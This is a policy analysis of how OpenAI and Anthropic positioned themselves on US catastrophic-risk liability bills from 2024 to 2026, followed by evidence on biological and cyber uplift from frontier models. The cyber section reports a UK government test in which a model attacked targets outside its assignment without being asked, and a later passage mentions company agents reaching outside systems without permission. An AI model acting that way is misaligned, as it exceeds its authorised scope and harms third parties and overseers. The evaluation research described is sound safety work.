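A frontier safety framework describes what a company will do to prevent a disaster, but not who pays if the company fails. Between 2024 and 2026, American lawmakers wrote several bills on catastrophic AI risk that addressed liability, and the companies took public positions on them. Those positions are a good test of the diversion version of the regulatory-strategy account. If companies talk about catastrophes to escape responsibility for present harms, one would expect them to accept rules about catastrophes in return for protection from lawsuits over present harms.

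The state can fine a company for breaking a rule, and victims can sue it for damages. Victims who sue usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care. Recklessness is harder to prove, because victims must show that the company knew about a serious risk and ignored it. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some very dangerous activities such as blasting, the company must pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful.

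| Bill | Liability term | OpenAI | Anthropic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | State fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, 30% for repeats | Opposed | Said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Governor vetoed it |
| Federal moratorium (2025) | Ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws | Wanted federal rules to override state ones | Opposed | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
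| California SB 53 (2025) | State fines of up to $1 million | Asked for other ways to comply, then welcomed it | Endorsed | Became law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | State fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Welcomed the final version | Welcomed the final version | Became law |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Immunity from damages after a catastrophe, with conditions | Supported | Opposed | No vote |
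| Illinois SB 3261 (2026) | State fines, including for child-safety failures | No reported position | Supported | No vote by mid-May |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | State fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Supported | Supported | Became law |

### California and New York

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from weapons, cyberattacks or a model acting on its own. If a violation caused death, serious damage or an imminent threat to public safety, California's Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation.

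OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should handle national security risks and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked the Senate to require licences, a heavier burden than anything in SB 1047. Google, Meta and a16z also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have applied to his own company, xAI.

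In July, Anthropic asked lawmakers to cut back enforcement that applied before any harm had occurred and instead hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes, with the quality of a company's safety plan counting for or against it in court. After the bill was amended, Amodei wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Accepting liability for catastrophes is hard to square with trying to avoid liability, but a company that thought catastrophes were imaginary could have made the same offer, expecting never to be held liable.

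OpenAI, the market leader, fought the bill, which counts against the barriers version of the regulatory-strategy account and fits the diversion version better. OpenAI said it preferred federal law, and that may also have been sincere, since it repeated the position in every later debate.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required developers to publish frameworks instead of imposing a duty of reasonable care, and limited fines to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

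OpenAI wrote to Newsom that August asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI welcomed the law after Newsom signed it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI publicly backed the law, which added transparency requirements but created no liability for damages.

New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised that version as too broad. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, she and the legislature agreed to limit the fines to $1 million and $3 million and to drop the ban. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed the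 act.

So the companies' support grew as the penalties shrank, which is consistent with the weak rules that most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had feared. Anthropic fits this pattern less well than OpenAI, because Anthropic had given SB 1047 qualified support while the bill still had larger fines and a duty of care.

One California bill, SB 813, came closer to an exchange. As first drafted in 2025, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits for personal injury or property damage. The defence would have covered some present harms, such as injury to a single user, as well as catastrophes. But the bill's main advocate was Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent certification, so the bill is weak evidence of what any frontier developer wanted.

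### Attempts to override state law

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws about AI, as part of a budget bill. The ban would have blocked state rules on catastrophic risk, deepfakes and biased hiring software. It exempted general laws that treat AI like other products, so ordinary negligence suits would probably have continued. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt, and the Senate removed it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

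OpenAI had already proposed a version of preemption that March, in its suggestions to the White House for a national AI plan. Under the proposal, companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government on testing and security would get protection from liability, including relief from state rules on the security of frontier models. No frontier developer is publicly known to have come closer to offering catastrophic-risk measures in exchange for legal protection, but the state rules OpenAI named were also about catastrophic risk.

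In the same document, OpenAI asked the government to protect its freedom to train models on copyrighted work, which many authors and publishers were challenging in court. Here OpenAI did use a security argument to seek relief from claims over a present harm, but the threat it cited was China winning the AI race, not engineered pathogens.

In March 2026 the Trump administration again urged Congress to override state AI laws, in a document with no legal force. The administration recommended that states not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (PPC Land, 2026). Later that year two House members, one from each party, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft is one of the places where lawmakers are considering independent audits of developers (DLA Piper, 2026).

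### Illinois: the bill OpenAI supported

In 2026 Illinois lawmakers had bills from both sides of this argument. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February. Cutinello (2026) calls the bill an OpenAI initiative in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's Global Affairs team testified for it.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". A harm was critical if a frontier model caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to come about through either a CBRN weapon or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield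 AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) lists the development of a CBRN weapon as a critical harm in its own right, but under the bill's definition a weapon would count only if the casualties or damage also reached the threshold.

To claim the protection, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on the model's safety tests at release.

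If a developer did all this but carelessly left a gap in its biology tests, and an attacker then used the model to make a weapon that injured 100 people, the victims could not recover damages from the developer by proving negligence. If the attack had injured 99 people and caused less than $1 billion in damage, the shield would not have applied and the victims could have sued under the ordinary rules, so the developer would have been more exposed to lawsuits after the smaller disaster.

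The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer did not need to publish anything for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference from one it had already evaluated. It could redact trade secrets from what it did publish, and no outsider had to audit the result. It could instead satisfy the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European code or to let a federal agency test its models, the same two alternatives OpenAI had asked Newsom to accept the summer before. Compliance with a similar law in another state would also have counted, so a company that already followed SB 53 might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything new.

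The shield would have covered only developers of frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. A start-up with a smaller model would have remained liable for negligence in the same disaster. This gives some support to the barriers version, although the size of the advantage depends on how likely a small model is to help cause a disaster on that scale.

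Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, asked two law professors about the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law does not usually consider a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

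The Price-Anderson Act limits what American nuclear companies can owe after an accident, but it also makes them pay into shared insurance pools that compensate victims. PPC Land reports that these pools paid about $71 million after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. SB 3444 had no insurance requirement, so the victims of a careless developer would have had to look elsewhere for money. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance as a better first step, partly because it would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are.

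OpenAI's spokeswoman Jamie Radice defended the bill as a way to reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Niedermeyer also warned against a "patchwork" of inconsistent state rules. That concern supports consistent safety rules but does little to explain why a careless company should not pay its victims.

### Illinois: the bill Anthropic supported

Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This overstates the bill, which would not have affected most suits over smaller harms. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill on catastrophic risk and child safety.

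The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* is the House companion to the Senate bill *SB3261* (2026), whose official summary gives the same title and purpose. The House bill would have required the largest frontier developers to write safety plans that, if they worked, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk, and would have banned them from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act has a ban like this.

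The same bill would have required companies to assess and reduce the risk that a chatbot would lead a child to self-harm or severe emotional distress. It covered chatbots that children were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users. Companies would have had 15 days to report a child's death or injury to the Attorney General.

Munis writes that developers would be "held liable" for such harm. Under the companion bill, this meant the Attorney General could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from the largest frontier developers and up to $50,000 from large chatbot companies. The bill gave families no new right to sue for damages.

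Anthropic's support for the bill is evidence against the claim that companies raise catastrophic risks to divert attention from present harms, because the company was asking for binding rules on both child safety and catastrophic risk. But Anthropic does not allow people under 18 to use Claude, while OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT. The child-safety rules would probably have cost OpenAI more, so a company seeking an advantage over its rival might have backed the same bill.

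### The law Illinois passed

Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said 90% of the Illinoisans his group polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. A question that broad would probably get a similar answer about most industries. Cunningham himself told Politico in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief for developers, because Illinois has long held corporations responsible for negligence.

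SB 3444 never reached a vote. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). SB 3261 was still in a subcommittee on 15 May, with no recorded vote and a week left before its deadline, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that another of Edly-Allen's bills, the AI Safety Measures Act, also went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May.

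Lawmakers inserted a measure with the same title as that third bill into SB 315, which they passed within days. Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reports votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as closely following the California and New York laws. All three apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, found small differences. Illinois and California define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, while New York sets the threshold for deaths or serious injuries at 100. Developers must report a serious incident within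 72 hours in Illinois and New York, and within 15 days in California.

Illinois adds an annual audit, starting in 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the report but can remove trade secrets and security details. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version.

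On liability, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is close to the opposite of SB 3444. Only the Attorney General can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and victims get no new right to sue. But the act preserves every right and remedy people already have under other laws, so someone injured in an AI-assisted attack could still sue a careless developer for negligence.

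The catastrophic-risk act leaves out the child-safety rules from SB 3261, but the Illinois Senate addressed some of these present harms in a separate bill, which it passed 57–0. That bill requires AI companies to detect signs that a user may be suicidal and refer the user to a crisis service.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. In a press release from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Anthropic said it was the first AI lab to do so. OpenAI called it an example of "reverse federalism", in which states lead the way to a national framework. OpenAI had been asking for immunity six weeks earlier but now accepted audits without it. Audits were probably easy for OpenAI to accept, but its support shows that it did not require immunity to back rules on catastrophic risk.

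Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and a16z, sent a letter asking lawmakers to reject the Illinois bill. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* quotes the group's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, calling the system "all liability and no standards", although the act creates no liability to victims. Partners may not share all of the group's positions, so the letter is weak evidence of Google's own view.

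### Lawsuits over suicides and books

While lawmakers debated possible catastrophes, people were suing AI companies over harms that had already happened. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. He had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before he killed himself. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the product. Seven more suits against the company followed in November, four of them over suicides. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' suits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy.

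Anthropic's largest known legal settlement was over copyright. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training a model on books could be fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. In September the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The total is 500 times the maximum fine for a repeat violation of the Illinois act.

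SB 3444 would not have helped in any of these suits, though they were the ones to escape if the purpose of talking about catastrophes was to escape liability. Each suicide case concerned one death or a few injuries, far below the threshold of 100, and copyright is federal law, which an Illinois statute cannot change. Gizmodo writes that the suicide suits almost certainly hastened OpenAI's efforts to get ahead of laws that would burden it. Those suits may have made the company more alert to liability in general, but the bill it supported covered a different kind.

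A strained reading of SB 3444 would connect it to chatbot suicides. Unlike SB 315, it did not require the deaths to come from a single incident. A company's lawyers might have tried to add up separate suicides until they reached 100, then argued that the chatbot's encouragement would have been a crime if a person had given it. A court could easily have rejected this argument, because the bill required the model to act without meaningful human intervention, and a suicidal user takes part in the conversation. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI had this use in mind.

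Industry groups openly fought liability for present harms. At the April hearing, lawmakers also discussed a bill by Senator Rachel Ventura that would treat AI as a product, partly because of AI's effects on hiring and lending. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association said that imposing liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment. Her objections, as Cutinello reports them, were about speech and the pace of technical change, not pandemics.

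In 2025 California enacted laws on catastrophic and present AI harms within weeks of each other. SB 53, the catastrophic-risk law, gives victims no right to sue, but SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that Newsom signed in October, lets an injured user claim at least $1,000 per violation. The private remedy is therefore stronger for the present harm, though one would expect the reverse if the companies' warnings about catastrophe had distracted lawmakers.

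No company is publicly known to have offered catastrophic-risk rules in exchange for protection from suits over suicides, discrimination or copyright. SB 3444 is better evidence for a different strategy, in which a company accepts paperwork requirements about catastrophes in exchange for protection from liability for them. A developer that considered mass-casualty attacks fictional would have had little reason to want that protection. OpenAI evidently thought such attacks were possible enough to want others to bear the losses, or thought that investors and insurers might consider them possible.

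### Money for elections

The companies' disagreement also reached election campaigns. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It supports one national set of AI rules in place of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

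In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal replacement. Leading the Future had raised about six times that amount in 2025. Neither figure shows how much the groups spent on a particular race or bill.

Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI did not fund the committee. His donations still make OpenAI's praise for state laws less credible, because its president was funding a campaign against the sponsor of one of them. Anthropic's gift is modest evidence of conviction, since it funded a campaign for rules that would also bind Anthropic. But Anthropic already followed most of those rules voluntarily, while its rivals would have had to catch up.

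The committees' budgets look large compared with ordinary lobbying. Tolomia, citing the campaign-finance group Issue One, reports that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025. That figure covers all their lobbying, including on subjects unrelated to AI.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed most clearly about liability for carelessness. OpenAI supported a proposed Illinois law under which a developer that carelessly contributed to a mass killing would owe the victims nothing. Anthropic opposed it, which was consistent with its 2024 proposals on SB 1047, where it accepted liability for actual catastrophes. In Brussels in 2022, in its letter to Newsom and again in Illinois, OpenAI consistently asked for rules that its existing practices would satisfy.

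The companies also disagreed about who should make the rules. Anthropic opposed the federal moratorium and gave money to a group that defends state laws. OpenAI backed state bills but argued that they should lead to a national framework. SB 3444 would have stopped applying as soon as overlapping federal rules took effect. SB 315 allows federal rules as a substitute only if they are at least as strict, including on audits.

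But both companies were content with laws that only a state attorney general can enforce. They also backed a maximum fine that is small for any company these laws cover. The $3 million limit in Illinois is 0.6% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which the main duties begin. Anthropic said SB 315 "takes the safety practices leading labs already follow voluntarily" and makes them a baseline. A former congressional staffer had predicted this to Wei and colleagues.

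OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions on bills that increase developers' liability would show more about how far the two companies differ. Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on such bills, on the theory that a company will take more care to prevent a disaster if it expects to pay for one. Neither company is publicly known to have endorsed them. Anthropic has opposed reducing liability below what the law already imposes, but it has not yet called for increasing it.

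## 2025 and 2026: what stronger models showed

While OpenAI and Anthropic argued over who should pay for an AI-assisted catastrophe, researchers gathered better evidence on whether a model could help cause one. In 2023 and January 2024, they had found little or no measurable uplift. The models of 2025 and 2026 were much stronger, and the results varied by hazard and type of test.

### Virology on paper

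SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in the spring of 2025. Its questions ask how to fix problems in virology experiments, often with an image, and SecureBio tried to write questions that nobody could answer from the internet alone. To get credit, a person or model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one. The expert virologists' average of 22.1% came from people with internet access, answering questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of them, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

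The strict scoring makes the experts look worse than they are. If every question had five statements, someone who judged 74% of the statements correctly would score about 22%, and someone who judged 85% correctly would score about 44%, roughly what o3 scored. So a modest difference in knowledge can produce a large difference in scores.

The result still surprised people, because SecureBio had meant to test the practical know-how scientists pick up at the bench. Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that people may call such knowledge "tacit" only because they can't hold all the scattered pieces in their heads without years of experience, whereas a model can.

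Passing the test did not determine which safeguards Anthropic applied to a model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored above the company's warning level, which was the experts' average, but Anthropic released it under its ordinary safeguards.

### The trial behind the decision on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial that measured uplift more directly. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025).

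The internet-only group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 2.53. The company had decided beforehand that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and a factor of 5 would significantly increase it.

Opus 4 was therefore below the threshold, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger. That was reasonable given how small the groups were. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 scores would have given a factor of almost 2.9.

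Anthropic's other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. On one of two long virology exercises the model scored 0.83, above the 0.80 that the company treated as a sign that it needed stricter safeguards, but it scored 0.72 on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than the previous Claude model. Deloitte's specialists thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also found that it made errors that would have caused many attackers to fail.

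Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter level in its scaling policy, and Sonnet 4 without it. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the extra safeguards, but its policy required them for any model it could not show to be far enough below the threshold. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, was firmer in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, where he said that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search and earlier models.

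The companies' language grew more confident over the following months. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 because of its "demonstrated capabilities", no longer only as a precaution. But Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates to the real world.

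### What outsiders could check

Anthropic designed the Opus 4 trial, set the thresholds and published the result. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that readers could not see the grading rubric or tell where the thresholds came from. Five times the internet-only score would have been 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

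Ho and Berg also noted that companies have an incentive to under-report dangerous abilities, because finding them leads to extra safeguards and delays. Critics such as Kayser-Bril suspect instead that companies gain from making their models sound dangerous. Outsiders who cannot see the rubric cannot rule out either motive.

They concluded that the companies' tests were not strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a weapon. They still thought Anthropic's decision was "largely justified", because the tests did not rule out the danger either. The two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic's policy required evidence of safety, so uncertainty was enough to trigger the stricter level.

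Companies also differed in how much they tested for biological risks. Ho and Berg found ten biological tests for Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and no published biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. When the Future of Life Institute reviewed seven companies in July 2025, it listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI and Meta had run such trials on earlier models. OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, so capability does not explain why only Opus 4 had a recent trial. Anthropic's closer ties to the safety movement are a better explanation.

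### 153 novices in a laboratory

Sceptics had pointed out for years that a written plan is not a weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for tests with proper controls and more realistic conditions. Anthropic ran a laboratory experiment with eight people in 2024. The company's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported that the experiment showed no sign of uplift, but the tasks were basic and even the participants without a model did surprisingly well.

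Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran a much larger experiment from June to August 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, the pandemic-prevention non-profit Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation funded it. Anthropic was among the companies that co-sponsored it through the Forum. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, but the funders had no authority over the design.

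*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, who worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks, using harmless materials, that together resembled the stages of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

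| Result | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Of these three differences, only the last was statistically significant. People with models also finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

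The main result is weaker evidence of no effect than it looks, because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. At the rates they observed, the experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis combining all five tasks, they estimated that a model made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which allows for a slight disadvantage, no effect or a substantial gain, but probably rules out a very large gain.

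People with models also got further, leading at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. This matters because a determined attacker would have more than eight weeks.

### Why the written and laboratory results differ

The participants in the laboratory could use Opus 4, the model that had more than doubled scores in Anthropic's written trial. Scoring explains part of the difference between the two results. Anthropic's graders gave partial credit for each step of a plan, while the laboratory's main measure counted only people who finished everything. Every participant in the written trial, with or without Opus 4, made at least one critical error, so both groups would have scored zero if Anthropic had counted only plans without such an error.

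The virology test also differs from laboratory work in that experts write its questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues found that models often gave wrong advice on one of the core tasks. People with models asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a novice learns some skills better by watching.

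The models may also have seemed less useful than they are because people used them poorly. Four in ten people with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. But people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

The laboratory trial also left out hard parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success would not have shown that a novice could make a weapon. But it tested mid-2025 models with beginners, and most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled people with bad intentions, whom neither trial studied.

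### Cyberattacks

Cyber capability is easier to measure than biological capability, because a tester can run a simulated attack from start to finish without hurting anyone. In August 2024, GPT-4o had solved 1% of professional-level hacking puzzles. By May 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in over 1,000 open-source software projects in one month. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), a newsletter issue drafted with Claude's help, describes Anthropic's report. About 91% of the reported flaws were real, and Mozilla's Firefox browser accounted for 271 flaws. These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, and finding a flaw is only the first part of an attack. But Mozilla and other partners had to check and repair the software, so the claims are harder to inflate than a score on a private test.

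The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has produced evidence from outside the companies. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported that models were improving on its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. In September it tested a version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, with the company's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment, through software they relied on, without being asked to. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

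A model that could carry out the attack but followed its instructions would score zero, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have been capable despite its low score. Astra's 29.2% shows that it could carry out the attack, at least in a simulation.

OpenAI had already made its own assessments. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "high" risk in cybersecurity, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra was "critical", the top level in its framework, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* reported that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's 2025 framework reserved the level, roughly, for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A company selling a model to programmers may benefit from a reputation for technical strength, so the announcement alone would be modest evidence, but the British results make it more credible.

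### How 272 experts ranked the risks

Evidence that a danger is real does not show that it should take priority over others. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists to compare 24 AI risks over the five years to 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

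Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A rating of 5 meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe, assuming companies and governments took no new precautions.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
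| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

All 272 experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% would have chosen each one. The experts agreed with the companies that weapons and cyberattacks belong near the top, but nearly three-quarters did not pick that category.

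The study does not show whether experts worried more about biology or cyber, because it put both in one category. An expert who feared an engineered pandemic would have given the same answer as one who feared a $100 billion wave of hacking. The panel was also not fully independent of the safety movement. Many of its members are listed as authors, and the author list includes people from RAND and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, as well as university researchers and people who work on fairness. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design.

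The experts also list two dangers that arise partly from the companies themselves: competition between developers and the concentration of power. None of the seven large American developers set a threshold for either in its first safety framework. This gives some support to critics who say companies chose to emphasise dangers that outsiders would cause.

### The capability account, hazard by hazard

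The results from 2025 and 2026 came too late to have caused AI companies to turn to bioweapon and cyber risks. They can show whether the forecasts behind that turn were good, and whether the models' capabilities explain what companies did afterwards.

Anthropic's July 2023 forecast of a real biological risk within two to three years was partly right. The expected results on written tasks arrived almost on schedule, but a laboratory trial run two years after the forecast found at most a modest benefit for novices. Model capability explains Anthropic's later decisions better than its first ones. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to the model with the larger measured uplift and not to the one with the smaller, as the capability account predicts. But the larger uplift was still below the company's own danger threshold, so caution also influenced the decision.

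The evidence that companies were responding to what models could do is strongest for cyberattacks. Models improved quickly, a government tester confirmed it, and OpenAI raised its risk rating as they did. Companies also wanted their models to be good at programming above all, so the danger grew out of ordinary product development. Yet Amodei had put biology ahead of cyber in his 2023 testimony. If measured ability had set the order, cyber would probably have come first. Biology ranked higher because of judgements about how bad an attack could be, which the safety movement and biosecurity specialists had been making for years.

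The account has less support for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither the Opus 4 trial nor the laboratory trial measured how much AI helps with them, but Anthropic's stricter safeguards covered them as well as biological weapons.

The safety movement's older fear was that AI systems would act outside human control. When Anthropic released Opus 4, its researchers all agreed that the model could not do the work of an entry-level colleague unaided. During 2026, agents run by AI companies accessed outside systems without permission. This makes the movement's early concern look better founded, but the companies had been testing for this danger since GPT-4. They began because people from the movement had raised the question, when models still failed at the tasks being tested.

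## 2025 and 2026: safeguards after Washington turned against AI regulation

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, having promised to undo his predecessor's AI rules. His return provides a rough test of the barriers version of the regulatory-strategy account. If companies guarded against weapons misuse mainly to win federal rules that would burden their rivals, they should have lost interest once such rules became unlikely. It is a much weaker test of the diversion version, because families and authors kept suing AI companies throughout 2025, so the companies still had a motive to divert attention from present harms.

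### What changed in Washington

On his first day in office, Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI. Biden had based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct private industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He added that when a large established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. The White House was now making the barriers argument that Marc Andreessen had made in 2023.

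The administration and its allies also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate rejected the House's proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In November, CNA's *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws* reported that officials had paused a draft order to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal money from them. Trump signed a similar order in December.

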